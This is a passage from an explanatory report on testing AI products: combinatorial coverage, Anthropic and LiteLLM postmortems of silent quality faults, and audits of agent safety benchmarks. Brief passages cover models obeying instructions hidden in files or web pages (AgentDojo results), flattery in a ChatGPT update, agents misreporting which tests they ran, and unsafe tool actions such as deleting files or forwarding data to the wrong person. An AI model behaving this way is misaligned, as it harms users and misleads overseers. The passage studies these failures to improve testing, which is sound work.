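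The best predictor was 3-way coverage, which explained an average of 59% of the variation in fault detection among randomly built suites. Qin and colleagues suggest that 2-way coverage reaches 100% too quickly to separate good suites from very good ones, while 4-way and higher coverage involves so many combinations that the scores become less informative. However, the usefulness of coverage varied widely, explaining about 95% of the variation in one version of the grep experiment but only 4% in one version of the experiment on the compression program gzip.

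The average probably makes coverage look somewhat better than it is. Larger suites cover more combinations and also find more faults, so some of the correlation may come from size alone. For the three largest programs, the researchers defined each fault as a set of value combinations and counted it as found whenever a test contained one of them. This assumes that the right combination always produces the failure, and that is the assumption AI products most clearly violate. The result is a good reason to prefer the suite with higher 3-way coverage when two suites cost the same, but it doesn't justify using a coverage percentage as an estimate of the share of faults found.

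Experiments with people also favour combinatorial testing. *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports ten projects at six companies in which one small team chose tests by hand and another used a pairwise tool. The pairwise teams found 2.4 times as many defects per hour and 13% more defects in total. The author who ran the comparison heads a company that sells such a tool, and all the projects tested conventional software.

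### Combined changes to a model's input

Researchers have also applied these methods to AI models, mostly by changing the input instead of the product's settings. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It used five kinds of change to the image, such as blur, and five to the question, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. In one case, a model correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question had some confused letters, but answered "Brown" when both changes were made.

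For the two Qwen models in the study, 26% and 29% of the questions that passed every test that changed one setting failed under at least one combination of settings. Only about 0.5% of the combined tests failed, so an average pass rate would have hidden the problem. About 90% of the failures recurred when the researchers reran the tests.

Pairwise testing did only moderately well. Wan and Wang treated the kind and strength of each of the two changes as four factors, which allows a pairwise array of 25 tests. On average, these arrays exposed 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two models. Choosing 25 combinations at random exposed about 44%, and starting with the strongest changes exposed 65% and 68%. Starting with combinations that had often caused failures in other models exposed the most, at 80%. Many of these failures required a particular kind and strength of both changes,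 and a pairwise array doesn't guarantee that every combination of four values is tested.

Of the questions that passed all 25 combinations with the changes at full strength, 11% to 14% failed at one or more weaker strengths. This is direct evidence that passing a test on one extreme input doesn't show that milder ones are safe. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current products. But a team with test records from earlier models could use the same idea by running the combinations that previously failed before the rest of its array.

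Testers can also predict the results of combinations that nobody has run. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) score each combination by the share of inputs that an image or language classifier still gets right. If three changes separately leave accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and their effects are independent, all three together should leave 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A clearly different result is evidence of an interaction. Many changes do interact, so Arif and colleagues train a separate model on the results for single changes and pairs to predict the results for three or four changes. Its predictions of overall accuracy were off by less than 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifier.

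The coding assistant's team could use the multiplication rule as a quick check, after adjusting for tasks that fail anyway. Suppose the assistant passes 80% of tasks in its default configuration, 72% at provider B and 76% in long sessions. The two changes multiply the pass rate by 0.9 and 0.95, so the assistant should pass about 68% of tasks in long sessions at provider B. If it passes only 50% in repeated runs, the team has probably found an interaction failure. Predictions can't replace such runs, because they can be accurate on average and still be far off for the one combination that is broken.

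## Interaction failures that passed the tests

Three incident reports describe faults that got past the tests of companies with large test suites. Two are from Anthropic, one covering August and September 2025 and the other March and April 2026. The third, *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), is from LiteLLM, whose gateway passes requests between AI products and providers. The reports cover seven changes that made Claude products worse or more expensive. Six had effects the engineers didn't intend. In the seventh, Anthropic knew about the loss of quality and judged it acceptable.

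### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

The first fault was a routing error. From August 5, 2025, it sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window of one million tokens, and the answers got worse. On August 29, engineers made a routine load balancing change that unintentionally sent many more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The postmortem doesn't explain why a long-context server would do badly on short requests.

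A fault in 0.8% of requests can affect many people, because a coding session contains many requests. If requests were independent, a user who sent 45 of them would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, though that figure includes the days when the rate was higher. The routing was also "sticky", so a server that had wrongly received one request was likely to get the follow-ups too. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The rate also varied by provider, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock but staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI, where a tester would have had almost no chance of seeing the fault.

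The second fault corrupted the output. On August 25, engineers deployed a wrong setting to Anthropic's own API servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer could contain a Thai or Chinese word, and code could contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. It didn't affect customers of the other two providers.

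The third fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Before drawing a token at random, the decoder ranks the candidates and keeps only the most likely ones, typically enough to make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Ranking is slow because Claude's models are spread across tens of chips or more, so Anthropic used a faster method called approximate top-k. Its errors were supposed to affect only the least likely tokens, where they would hardly matter.

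In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to mismatched numerical precision. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chips, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. In this 16-bit format, 0.400 and 0.401 both become about 0.4004, while the 32-bit format keeps them apart. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens as the most probable, and the top token could be dropped.

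A rewrite in late August 2025 fixed the precision problem, so the engineers removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had accidentally been hiding a separate bug in approximate top-k, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Once the workaround was gone, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were enabled. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

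### Why benchmarks and canary releases missed them

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, then deploys them to a small canary group. The company says its evaluations were too noisy and didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A coding agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message, correct the line and still pass the task, so the pass rate doesn't change even though the user has waited longer and paid for the extra tokens.

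Low failure rates made problems harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose a team runs 50 tasks five times each, and 0.8% of sessions start on a wrong server and stay there. About two of the 250 sessions would be affected, and even if the model failed both, the team couldn't tell those failures from ordinary variation.

Anthropic doesn't say why the canary groups showed nothing. Low rates are a likely reason here too, since a small group may not produce enough extra complaints for anyone to notice. Timing probably also mattered for the misrouting. The fault was 24 days old when the load-balancing change made it serious, so a canary release of the original change could have shown only the 0.8% misrouting rate. Engineers had little reason to expect a load-balancing change to affect the quality of answers, and they didn't immediately connect the two when complaints jumped on August 29.

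Privacy controls also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The three faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random variation. Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month.

### A trade-off and two defects in Claude Code

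The spring 2026 changes were in Claude Code's harness and also affected two products built on the same code. The API worked normally throughout.

The first change lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort scored slightly lower and was much faster on most tasks, so on March 4 the company made it the default and explained why in an in-product message. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company restored high effort on April 7.

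This trade-off was based on a misjudgment of what customers wanted. The tests had measured the loss of quality, and the product worked as its engineers intended. Testing more configurations wouldn't have corrected the mistake, but a trial with some customers might have. The decision may also have made the real defects harder to find, because complaints could easily be attributed to it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic initially responded to critics by pointing to changes it had already announced in its changelog.

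The second change, on March 26, was supposed to reduce the processing needed to resume an old session. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model has a record of why it made each edit. The provider caches the processed history so that it doesn't have to process it again for the next request, but the cache expires after an idle hour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team on an extreme case, a session of 900,000 tokens, where one message after a break could consume a significant part of a customer's usage limit. Anthropic's solution was to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, and then let new reasoning accumulate as usual.

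Because of a bug, the deletion never stopped. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request in that session made the API keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. The model kept working with less and less of a record of its plan, so it repeated itself and made odd tool calls. The deletions also prevented the cache from working, and Anthropic believes this is why other users hit their limits sooner than expected.

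The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff. Anthropic calls sessions left idle for over an hour a "corner case", but some customers use them routinely. devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks* reports that the programmer Simon Willison had 11 sessions open when the postmortem came out and did much of his prompting in stale ones.

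The third change was a sentence in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the instruction shipped with the new model on April 16. After the complaints, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

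The model followed the instruction as written, but the change counts as a defect here because it unintentionally harmed the model's coding. The evidence for that harm is limited. A team that runs many evaluations will sometimes see a 3% drop by chance, and Anthropic doesn't publish the number of tasks or the results of the other evaluations. Chance is less likely because two models showed the same drop, though both results may come from the same tasks. Removing an instruction takes little effort, so Anthropic didn't need strong evidence to do it.

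### How two experiments hid the deletion bug

Masking occurs when one condition stops a fault from showing. The December workaround masked the top-k bug, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard to reproduce. One experiment involved how the server queued messages and ran only inside Anthropic, so employees weren't using quite the same product as customers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the public build. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

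Each mask adds a condition that a test must meet to expose a failure. Without the experiments, a tester would have needed only an idle hour and a few more turns after it. With them, the tester also needed a session with no queuing experiment and no display change. A simplified version treats these as three on-off factors and assumes that only one of the eight possible configurations fails. Pairwise testing needs four tests, and there are exactly two sets of four that work. Each configuration is in one of the two sets, so a team that picked a set at random would have a 50% chance of catching the bug. Three-way testing would always catch it, because it runs all eight configurations.

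This is a reason to list internal experiments as factors, even when they seem to affect only the display. If there are too many to list, the team can at least run its regression suite once with every experiment turned off and once with the exact settings customers have. It also helps to remove old experiments, as OpenAI's Codex team did with its feature flags.

### A fault that showed only on the bill

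The LiteLLM fault arose from system messages sent in the middle of a conversation, which Claude Opus 4.8 became the first model to accept on May 28, 2026. Claude Code started sending them the same day, with no entry in its changelog. Older models reject such messages with an error, so Claude Code checks the model's name for a version number before sending them. But some companies give models their own names, and when Claude Code found no version number in a name such as "bedrock-claude", it treated the model as having the newest features. If the model was an older one, sessions on Bedrock began to fail partway through.

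One customer solved this with a patch that moved every system message to the top of requests to Invoke, one of Bedrock's two APIs for Claude. The other, Converse, already required that arrangement. LiteLLM adopted the patch and released it to everyone on July 4.

The errors stopped, but most of the caching stopped too. A provider can reuse its earlier work on a prompt only up to the first point where the new request differs from the old one. Adding a system message at the end of a conversation leaves everything before it unchanged, but putting it at the top changes the beginning of the prompt, so the provider has to process the whole conversation again. Claude Code added a system message about every three turns. For the customers who reported the problem, the cache hit rate fell from roughly 90% to 25–45%.

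Anthropic's prices show what this does to a bill. Reading a token from the cache costs 0.1 times the normal price, and writing one to the five-minute cache costs 1.25 times. If 90% of input tokens come from the cache and the rest are written to it, the average cost per token is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.215

times the normal price. If only 45% come from the cache, it is about 0.73, and with 25% it is about 0.96. The input therefore becomes 3.4 to 4.5 times as expensive. Customers' total spending rose by less, to two or three times the earlier level, probably because the price of the output hadn't changed.

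LiteLLM had tested the patch with single requests and checked that the error was gone. A single request can't reveal a caching problem because it has no earlier turn to reuse. Every answer was correct and every status code indicated success. The human reviewer saw a small patch with passing tests, and the automated reviewers raised no objection either. A customer noticed the higher spending on July 6 and sent a detailed report on July 8. LiteLLM reproduced the fault that day and released a fix two days later. The fix took three code changes because the right place for a system message depends on the combination of API and model.

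### How the defects got past testing

The table leaves out the lower effort setting, since Anthropic's tests had detected its effect. The last column is partly inference, because neither company has published a full list of its tests.

| Defect | What had to coincide | Checks it passed | How people found it | Why the checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Short Sonnet 4 request, long-context server | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, canary release | User complaints, then an investigation | Insensitive evaluation |
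| Output corruption | Wrong setting, TPU server, one of three models | The same | The same | Insensitive evaluation; nothing measured stray characters |
| Top-k bug | TPU server, certain batch sizes and model configurations, no workaround | The same | Investigation, then complaints about Opus 3 | Masking until August; then an untested combination and insensitive evaluation |
| Deleted reasoning | Idle hour, more turns afterwards, no masking experiment | Code reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, staff use | User complaints, then over a week of investigation | Masking; test build unlike the public build; untested combination |
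| Length limit | New instruction, other prompt changes | Weeks of internal tests and evaluations | User complaints, then removal of single prompt lines | Insensitive evaluation |
| Lost caching | New gateway version, Invoke, Claude Code, recent or renamed model, several turns | Single requests, human and automated review | A customer's bill | Untested combination; nothing measured caching |

Customers noticed all six failures before the companies' own checks caught them. In three cases the main obstacle was an insensitive evaluation, which testing more configurations doesn't fix. Sensitivity depends partly on sample size. MarginLab, an independent site, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day, and *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* puts the smallest change the site's daily results can establish at about 14 points, far more than the 3% drop from the length limit.

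Pass rates can also be the wrong measure. In an audit described by InfoQ, Claude Code user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files, containing nearly 235,000 tool calls, and found that it had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but counting how often an agent reads a file before editing it requires no grader, and the count might change before the pass rate does.

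Tests can't detect a change in a quantity that nobody records. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study of seven kinds of failure in AI agents, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluation periods while the variety of the answers fell by a factor of 6.5. When OpenAI released its flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, none of its release evaluations tracked flattery. Some of these gaps are easy to close. LiteLLM already had access to the number of tokens read from the cache, so the coding assistant's team could log it in the live tests it already runs.

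*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which covers 22 silent failures in one agent system, analyses such incidents differently. For each failure, the system's developers recorded a trigger, an amplifier that spread the damage and a "concealer" that kept people from noticing. They also asked which harmless conditions had coincided for the first time, to explain why the failure happened when it did. In the misrouting case, the trigger would be the routing error of August 5, the amplifier the load-balancing change and the concealer a set of noisy evaluations. Separating them is useful because each needs a different remedy. Fixing only the routing code would have left the evaluations just as insensitive.

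Six defects from two companies are a small sample, but studies of open-source inference backends have found many faults of the same kind. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 reports of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, in which the backend kept answering but gave worse answers, and analyzed the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was a lower benchmark score with text that still looked normal. About a fifth of the errors came purely from numerical precision. One fault in vLLM cut the Gemma 3 model's accuracy on HellaSwag by nearly 30%, and developers misdiagnosed it for months. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study of 929 bugs in five backends, where over 35% of the bugs caused no crash. It also cites a study in which existing tests had missed most of the bugs.

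Published incidents probably understate the problem. *FailureAtlas* (2026) distinguishes loud failures, which set off alarms, from silent ones, which return a success code and pass every health check. It argues that bug trackers and postmortems contain too few silent failures because most companies have no way to notice them. Its own catalogue has only three loud entries and two silent ones, so it can't show how large the bias is. But the direction of the bias is hard to dispute, since all six defects in the table became public only because customers had noticed something wrong.

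### Whether covering arrays would have caught them

More systematic coverage of combinations would have helped with at most three of the six defects. One factor is always the new version, which a team testing a release uses in every test. A failure that needs the new version and two other settings is therefore a two-factor failure for the team.

**Misrouting.** Pairwise testing would have included short requests to Sonnet 4, but the tester doesn't choose the server. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a tester needs 287 independent requests for a 90% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and then someone has to recognise that the answer is worse. Engineers at Anthropic could have made the server type a factor and deliberately sent short requests to the long-context servers. Pairwise testing would then have guaranteed that this combination was tested, and the only remaining problem would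 have been that the evaluation wasn't sensitive enough to detect worse answers.

**Output corruption.** A pairwise array with chip and model as factors would have run the affected models on TPUs, but Anthropic's ordinary tests presumably did too. The fault was only occasional, so the tests needed many outputs, along with a check for characters from the wrong alphabet. That check takes little enough compute to run on every output a team already has, but it would miss the syntax errors, which need a separate check.

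**The top-k bug.** The bug depended partly on batch size, which a product team can't choose because it depends on what other customers are doing. Even three-way testing of the product's settings would therefore have caught the failure only by chance. Anthropic could have tested the ranking step separately, with many batch sizes and model configurations, and compared each result with an exact ranking. Such a test wouldn't need to allow for random variation or differences in wording. Anthropic eventually demonstrated the bug in a similar way, by showing that the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. The test would also have to run without debugging tools, because they could change the outcome.

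**Deleted reasoning.** Seven of the 20 tests in the coding assistant's array use a resumed session, and any of them could expose this bug if the test continued for several turns and no experiment masked it. But the array includes resumed sessions only because Anthropic's bug is now public. Once the two experiments are also on the list, we need three-way coverage to be sure of exposing the bug.

**The length limit.** Neither pairwise nor three-way testing of configurations addresses this failure, because the drop appeared in both models that Anthropic retested and needed no unusual setting. However, each line of a system prompt can be treated as an on-off factor, and Anthropic says that the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line at a time reveals a harmful pair if the harm requires both lines, but not if either line is enough, because the other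 remains in the prompt. Pairwise testing would include a prompt with both lines removed, which would reveal the problem if the evaluation could detect the improvement.

With the gateway version held constant, the **lost caching** fault still required four conditions: Invoke, Claude Code, a recent or renamed model, and a multi-turn conversation. Three-way testing would have combined Invoke, Claude Code and a multi-turn conversation in one test, but that test would have triggered the fault only if its model was also recent or renamed. Only four-way testing guarantees a test with all four conditions. Even then, LiteLLM would have recorded a pass, because it checked only the status code and the answer. A single realistic Claude Code session with a check on cached tokens would have caught the fault.

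Finding the cause after a test fails is a separate task. In over 60% of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied, developers looked for the cause by switching settings on and off, and in about half they compared the results with another backend. The researchers' tool, Ekka, automates the comparison by looking for the first component whose internal numbers differ from those of a trusted version. It identified the right cause on the first attempt in 80% of benchmark cases, at about $30 each. It needs the model's weights and code, so it would suit a company like Anthropic but not its customers.

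### What the companies changed

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with the exact version and accepted a small loss of speed. It added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working servers from broken ones. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use, which addresses the misrouting directly. It also promised to build better tools for investigating complaints while protecting privacy.

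The limited evidence on these remedies is somewhat favourable. During the 2026 investigation, Anthropic could rule out its API and inference servers immediately, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find faults in them. The company doesn't say whether this was because of the new evaluations.

Tests didn't protect the Claude Code harness from a fault introduced on January 26, 2026, which the team withdrew two days later. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team described the fault in a Hacker News discussion, a copy of which is on frontpage. Shihipar wrote that "harnesses are hard to eval" and that the team had added tests for this particular fault. Those tests didn't catch the deletion bug, which lasted 15 days that spring. The discussion was about MarginLab's finding that the pass rate had dropped by about 4% over a month. The January fault can't fully explain that drop, because it lasted three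 days and would have had to lower the pass rate by about 40 points on each of them. Part of the drop may have been noise.

Anthropic's second set of remedies focused on the harness. Besides moving more employees onto the public build, the company promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality would get a trial period and a gradual release. The company also gave its automated code reviewer access to more of the surrounding code. In a retrospective test with that access, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but the test used code known to contain a bug, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code.

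Three months later, some of these measures were in use. In an interview published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Shihipar and a colleague, Cat Wu, said that a named person has to approve every change to the system prompt and that different models now get different prompts. The team adds code changes that caused incidents to the tests for its automated reviewer. It is also turning common complaints into tests, such as Claude Code stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. When Willison asked about prompt changes, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence", and said that these tests don't cover everything.

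The new release process had at least one lapse that summer. After changing how Claude Code asks its users questions, Thariq Shihipar apologised and said that the change "did not meet our bar". Feedback inside the company had been good, but the change should have been optional at first and listed in the changelog. Again, employees' reactions didn't predict those of customers. A dispute about the length limit also remains unresolved. InfoQ reports that one user still found instructions to be brief in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user's workaround reportedly improved the output, but it countered five problems at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

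LiteLLM's remedies are easier to assess because the company published updates. By July 21, it had live tests that fail if a system message in mid-conversation makes a session lose its cached history. It also ran simulated Claude Code sessions weekly on Anthropic's API and Bedrock, in a test that fails if errors, caching, response times or spending move outside their normal range. Through live checks, LiteLLM found that Vertex AI and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, needed the same treatment of system messages as Invoke, and it corrected its code for both. A longer test session of about 250,000 tokens was still unfinished.

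Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer also say that LiteLLM now accepts a bug fix only after it works with the customer's actual application, and that a daily automated check will look for changes in Anthropic's documentation. The documentation check would have revealed the new message type five weeks before the faulty release. But in mid-July the documentation still listed the feature as unavailable on Bedrock, although LiteLLM's own measurements showed that it was available, so the live tests are more dependable than the documentation check.

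## Covering the behaviours that could go wrong

LiteLLM's tests would have missed the caching fault in any configuration, because none of them measured caching. Running a suite in more settings does not increase the range of behaviours it checks. The coding assistant's team could run its 50 tasks in all 1,080 configurations and still not learn whether the assistant deletes files without asking, if no task gives the assistant a reason to delete a file and no oracle checks for deletions.

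Behaviours are also harder to count than settings. The team knows its settings because it built the menus, but it has to write the list of behaviours itself, and nobody can prove that list is complete.

### Where the list comes from

Requirements are the easiest place to start. A team can turn each requirement in its system prompt, its documentation and any rules that apply to the product into something to check. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, did this with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They took 13 capabilities and nine tendencies from it, then used a language model to match 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks to them. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of whether a model makes things up, while five of the 22 items, including evading human oversight and colluding with other AI systems, had no questions.

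The six benchmarks mostly contain exam and general-knowledge questions, so the gaps don't show that AI companies never test for these things in other ways. The study is more useful as a warning that a high question count doesn't guarantee good coverage. Handling images, sound and other media seemed well covered, with 9,502 questions, but most of them only describe a picture in words, so a model that can't read images could answer them.

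A team can use published risk categories to find items that its own documents leave out. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks with ten categories of risk. Nine benchmarks focus on problems between agents, but none focuses on robustness, which includes behaving consistently when a user rephrases a request. Seven focus on memory, but none tests whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when its harness shortens a long conversation. This gap matters to the team because many coding assistants routinely shorten conversations.

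Incidents and user reports reveal failures that few people would have thought of, such as Thai characters in an English answer. But a list made from incidents alone includes a failure only after it has happened. Anthropic warns that teams without good evaluations get stuck finding problems in production, where fixing one failure creates others.

Exploratory testing can find some of these problems earlier. It includes sessions in which testers use the product without a script, and programs that make thousands of small changes to an input and look for unusual results. Testers add each problem found to the list, with a repeatable test for it.

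### A grid for the coding assistant

A behaviour may go wrong in one kind of task but not in another, so the team can draw up a table of its listed behaviours against its task types. Suppose its 50 tasks are 25 bug fixes, 15 new features, six explanations of code and four dependency updates, which move a project to a newer version of a library. Each cell gives the number of tasks of that type with an oracle for that behaviour, and a dash marks a combination that makes no sense.

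| Behaviour | Source | Fix a bug | Add a feature | Explain code | Update a dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | Requirements | 25 | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Finishes every part of a long request | User reports | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes only what the task needs | User reports | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Asks before deleting files | Requirements | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Ignores instructions hidden in files or web pages | Risk categories | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
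| Keeps to an early instruction after the harness shortens the conversation | Risk categories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports truthfully which tests it ran | Exploratory testing | 3 | 0 | – | 0 |

Ten of the 26 usable cells (38%) contain a test. The first row is full, and the suite's overall pass rate comes from that row, so the gaps below it are easy to overlook. The sixth row is empty because none of the 50 tasks lasts long enough for the harness to shorten anything.

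The team could fill all 16 empty cells with as few as four long tasks, one per column, because one task can check several behaviours. For example, a request for a new feature could have five parts, start with an instruction to leave one folder alone, and include a file with a hidden command. But an assistant that gets stuck on the second part never reaches the later checks, so separate tasks are better for the behaviours that would do the most damage.

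The team can decide which cells to fill first by estimating how often each situation arises and how much harm a failure would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real chats. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, answered 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones, which works out to about 1 and 7 harmful answers per 100,000 requests overall. The formula leaves out severity, so the team has to add it. For example, deleting a developer's only copy of a file is harmful enough to be worth testing even if the situation rarely comes up.

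A risk may be badly tested even when its cell in the grid is filled. Li, Fung and colleagues ran 12 models on two benchmarks of prompt injection, the risk in the grid's fifth row. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden instructions in 100% of cases on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. Either benchmark would have filled the cell, but they would have led to opposite conclusions.

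### An audit of tool-call safety tests

A grid can't reveal a missing row. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, tried to measure how much existing lists leave out. Their audit, published in March, covers three benchmarks of whether agents use tools safely, in 12 environments such as email and travel booking. It has three stages:

1. **Enumerating cases.** A language model reads the list of an agent's tools and describes 25 ways in which a series of tool calls could end badly. It then turns each into 20 test cases with different users and circumstances, for a total of 500 per environment. In one example, a user asks an email agent to forward financial results to "the billing head". The contact search finds two people, one of them an outside contractor, and the agent picks the first.
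2. **Deriving rules.** For each case in the existing benchmark, a language model writes a rule that should prevent the failure if a developer adds it to the system prompt. A program selects the rule that makes the most cases safe, then the one that makes the most remaining cases safe, and so on. People remove duplicates. For one benchmark's email environment this left 12 rules.
3. **Counting what the rules miss.** The agent runs the new cases with each rule in turn, and a grader removes any case that becomes safe.

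The cases left at the end give the uncovered rate:

uncovered rate = (generated cases still unsafe after every rule) / (all generated cases)

The rules represent everything a developer could have learned from the benchmark. If a case still goes wrong with all these lessons available, the benchmark didn't cover it. This test is more objective than asking whether two cases look alike, because two cases count as the same problem only if the same rule fixes both.

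The table shows the rates for Agent-SafetyBench, the broadest of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Email | Health | Travel | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 56.4% | 69.6% | 51.8% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.2% | 62.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.0% | 39.8% | 46.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 18.2% | 21.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.4% | 36.8% | 21.2% | 19.6% |
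| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 17.6% | 26.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 13.4% | 8.0% | 7.6% |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered is too simple, because the rate depends heavily on the model tested. The same benchmark has an average rate of about 60% with GPT-4o mini and 10% with GPT-5. A model lowers the rate if it handles a case safely without any rule, or if it is too weak to finish the harmful action, even though the benchmark is no more complete. Weakness may explain Llama's low rates, since it completed only 56% to 72% of ordinary tasks, against 84% to 92% for GPT-4o mini. The conclusion also doesn't hold for AgentHarm, another of the three benchmarks, where every rate was below 20%.

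The rate also doesn't measure how likely a customer is to run into an unsafe action, because the cases are deliberately hard. The model that generated them was instructed to discard any pattern that a simple rule would block. The gaps are real, but their size is uncertain because the rate also depends on the grader. With a different grader, GPT-4o mini's rate for email fell from 56.4% to 45.8%.

Chen and colleagues also varied the test budget in two environments, using GPT-4o mini. They calculated the rate from the first 10 generated cases, then the first 20, and so on up to 100. It rose at first and then levelled off, at a different level in each environment. They interpret the rise as growing coverage. But the rate is the share of cases that fail, so it shouldn't rise with the number of cases unless the later ones are harder, and with only 10 cases a single result moves it by ten points.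 The plateau means that new cases keep failing at about the same rate, not that the unsafe patterns have run out.

A team deciding whether to write more tests would learn more from the number of new patterns in each batch. The audit identifies these patterns using a grid that combines five ways for a fault to enter, such as ambiguous or outdated information, with four points in the agent's work, from looking something up to checking the result. It then compares the circumstances of cases in the same cell. In most environments, more than half of the cases the audit found had no match in the original benchmark.

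The coding assistant's team could think of an example for each of those 20 cells. For outdated information at the moment of acting, an example might be that the assistant reads a file, the developer edits it, and the assistant then saves its older version over the edit. The team's grid has no row for this kind of failure.

### Which parts of a prompt the tests exercise

Much of what a product should do is already written down in prompts. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, July 2026) proposes measuring how many of a prompt's requirements a test suite exercises. The measure is designed for programs that a language model writes from a prompt. The usual measure for such programs is code coverage, the share of lines that run during testing, but it doesn't account for missing features because they have no lines to run.

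In one example, the prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from *n* to *m*, rounds the result and converts it to binary, but returns −1 if *n* is greater than *m*. A faulty program leaves out the check for *n* being greater than *m*. Two tests in which *n* is not greater than *m* run every line of the program, so code coverage is 100%, but neither test reveals the fault.

Prompt coverage starts by splitting the prompt into separate requirements. A language model then receives the whole prompt and one test, and the researchers measure how surprising the model would find the answer that the test follows from the prompt. They measure again after increasing the model's attention to one requirement, which gives those words more influence on the result. If the surprise falls by enough, the test covers that requirement:

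*H*(test | prompt, more attention to *Rᵢ*) − *H*(test | prompt) < *τ*

Here *H* is the surprise, *Rᵢ* is the requirement and *τ* is a threshold at or below zero. The coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

To see whether this helps find faults, the researchers collected 156 faulty programs whose existing tests had missed the fault. GPT-4.1 nano then wrote extra tests, guided by either code coverage or prompt coverage.

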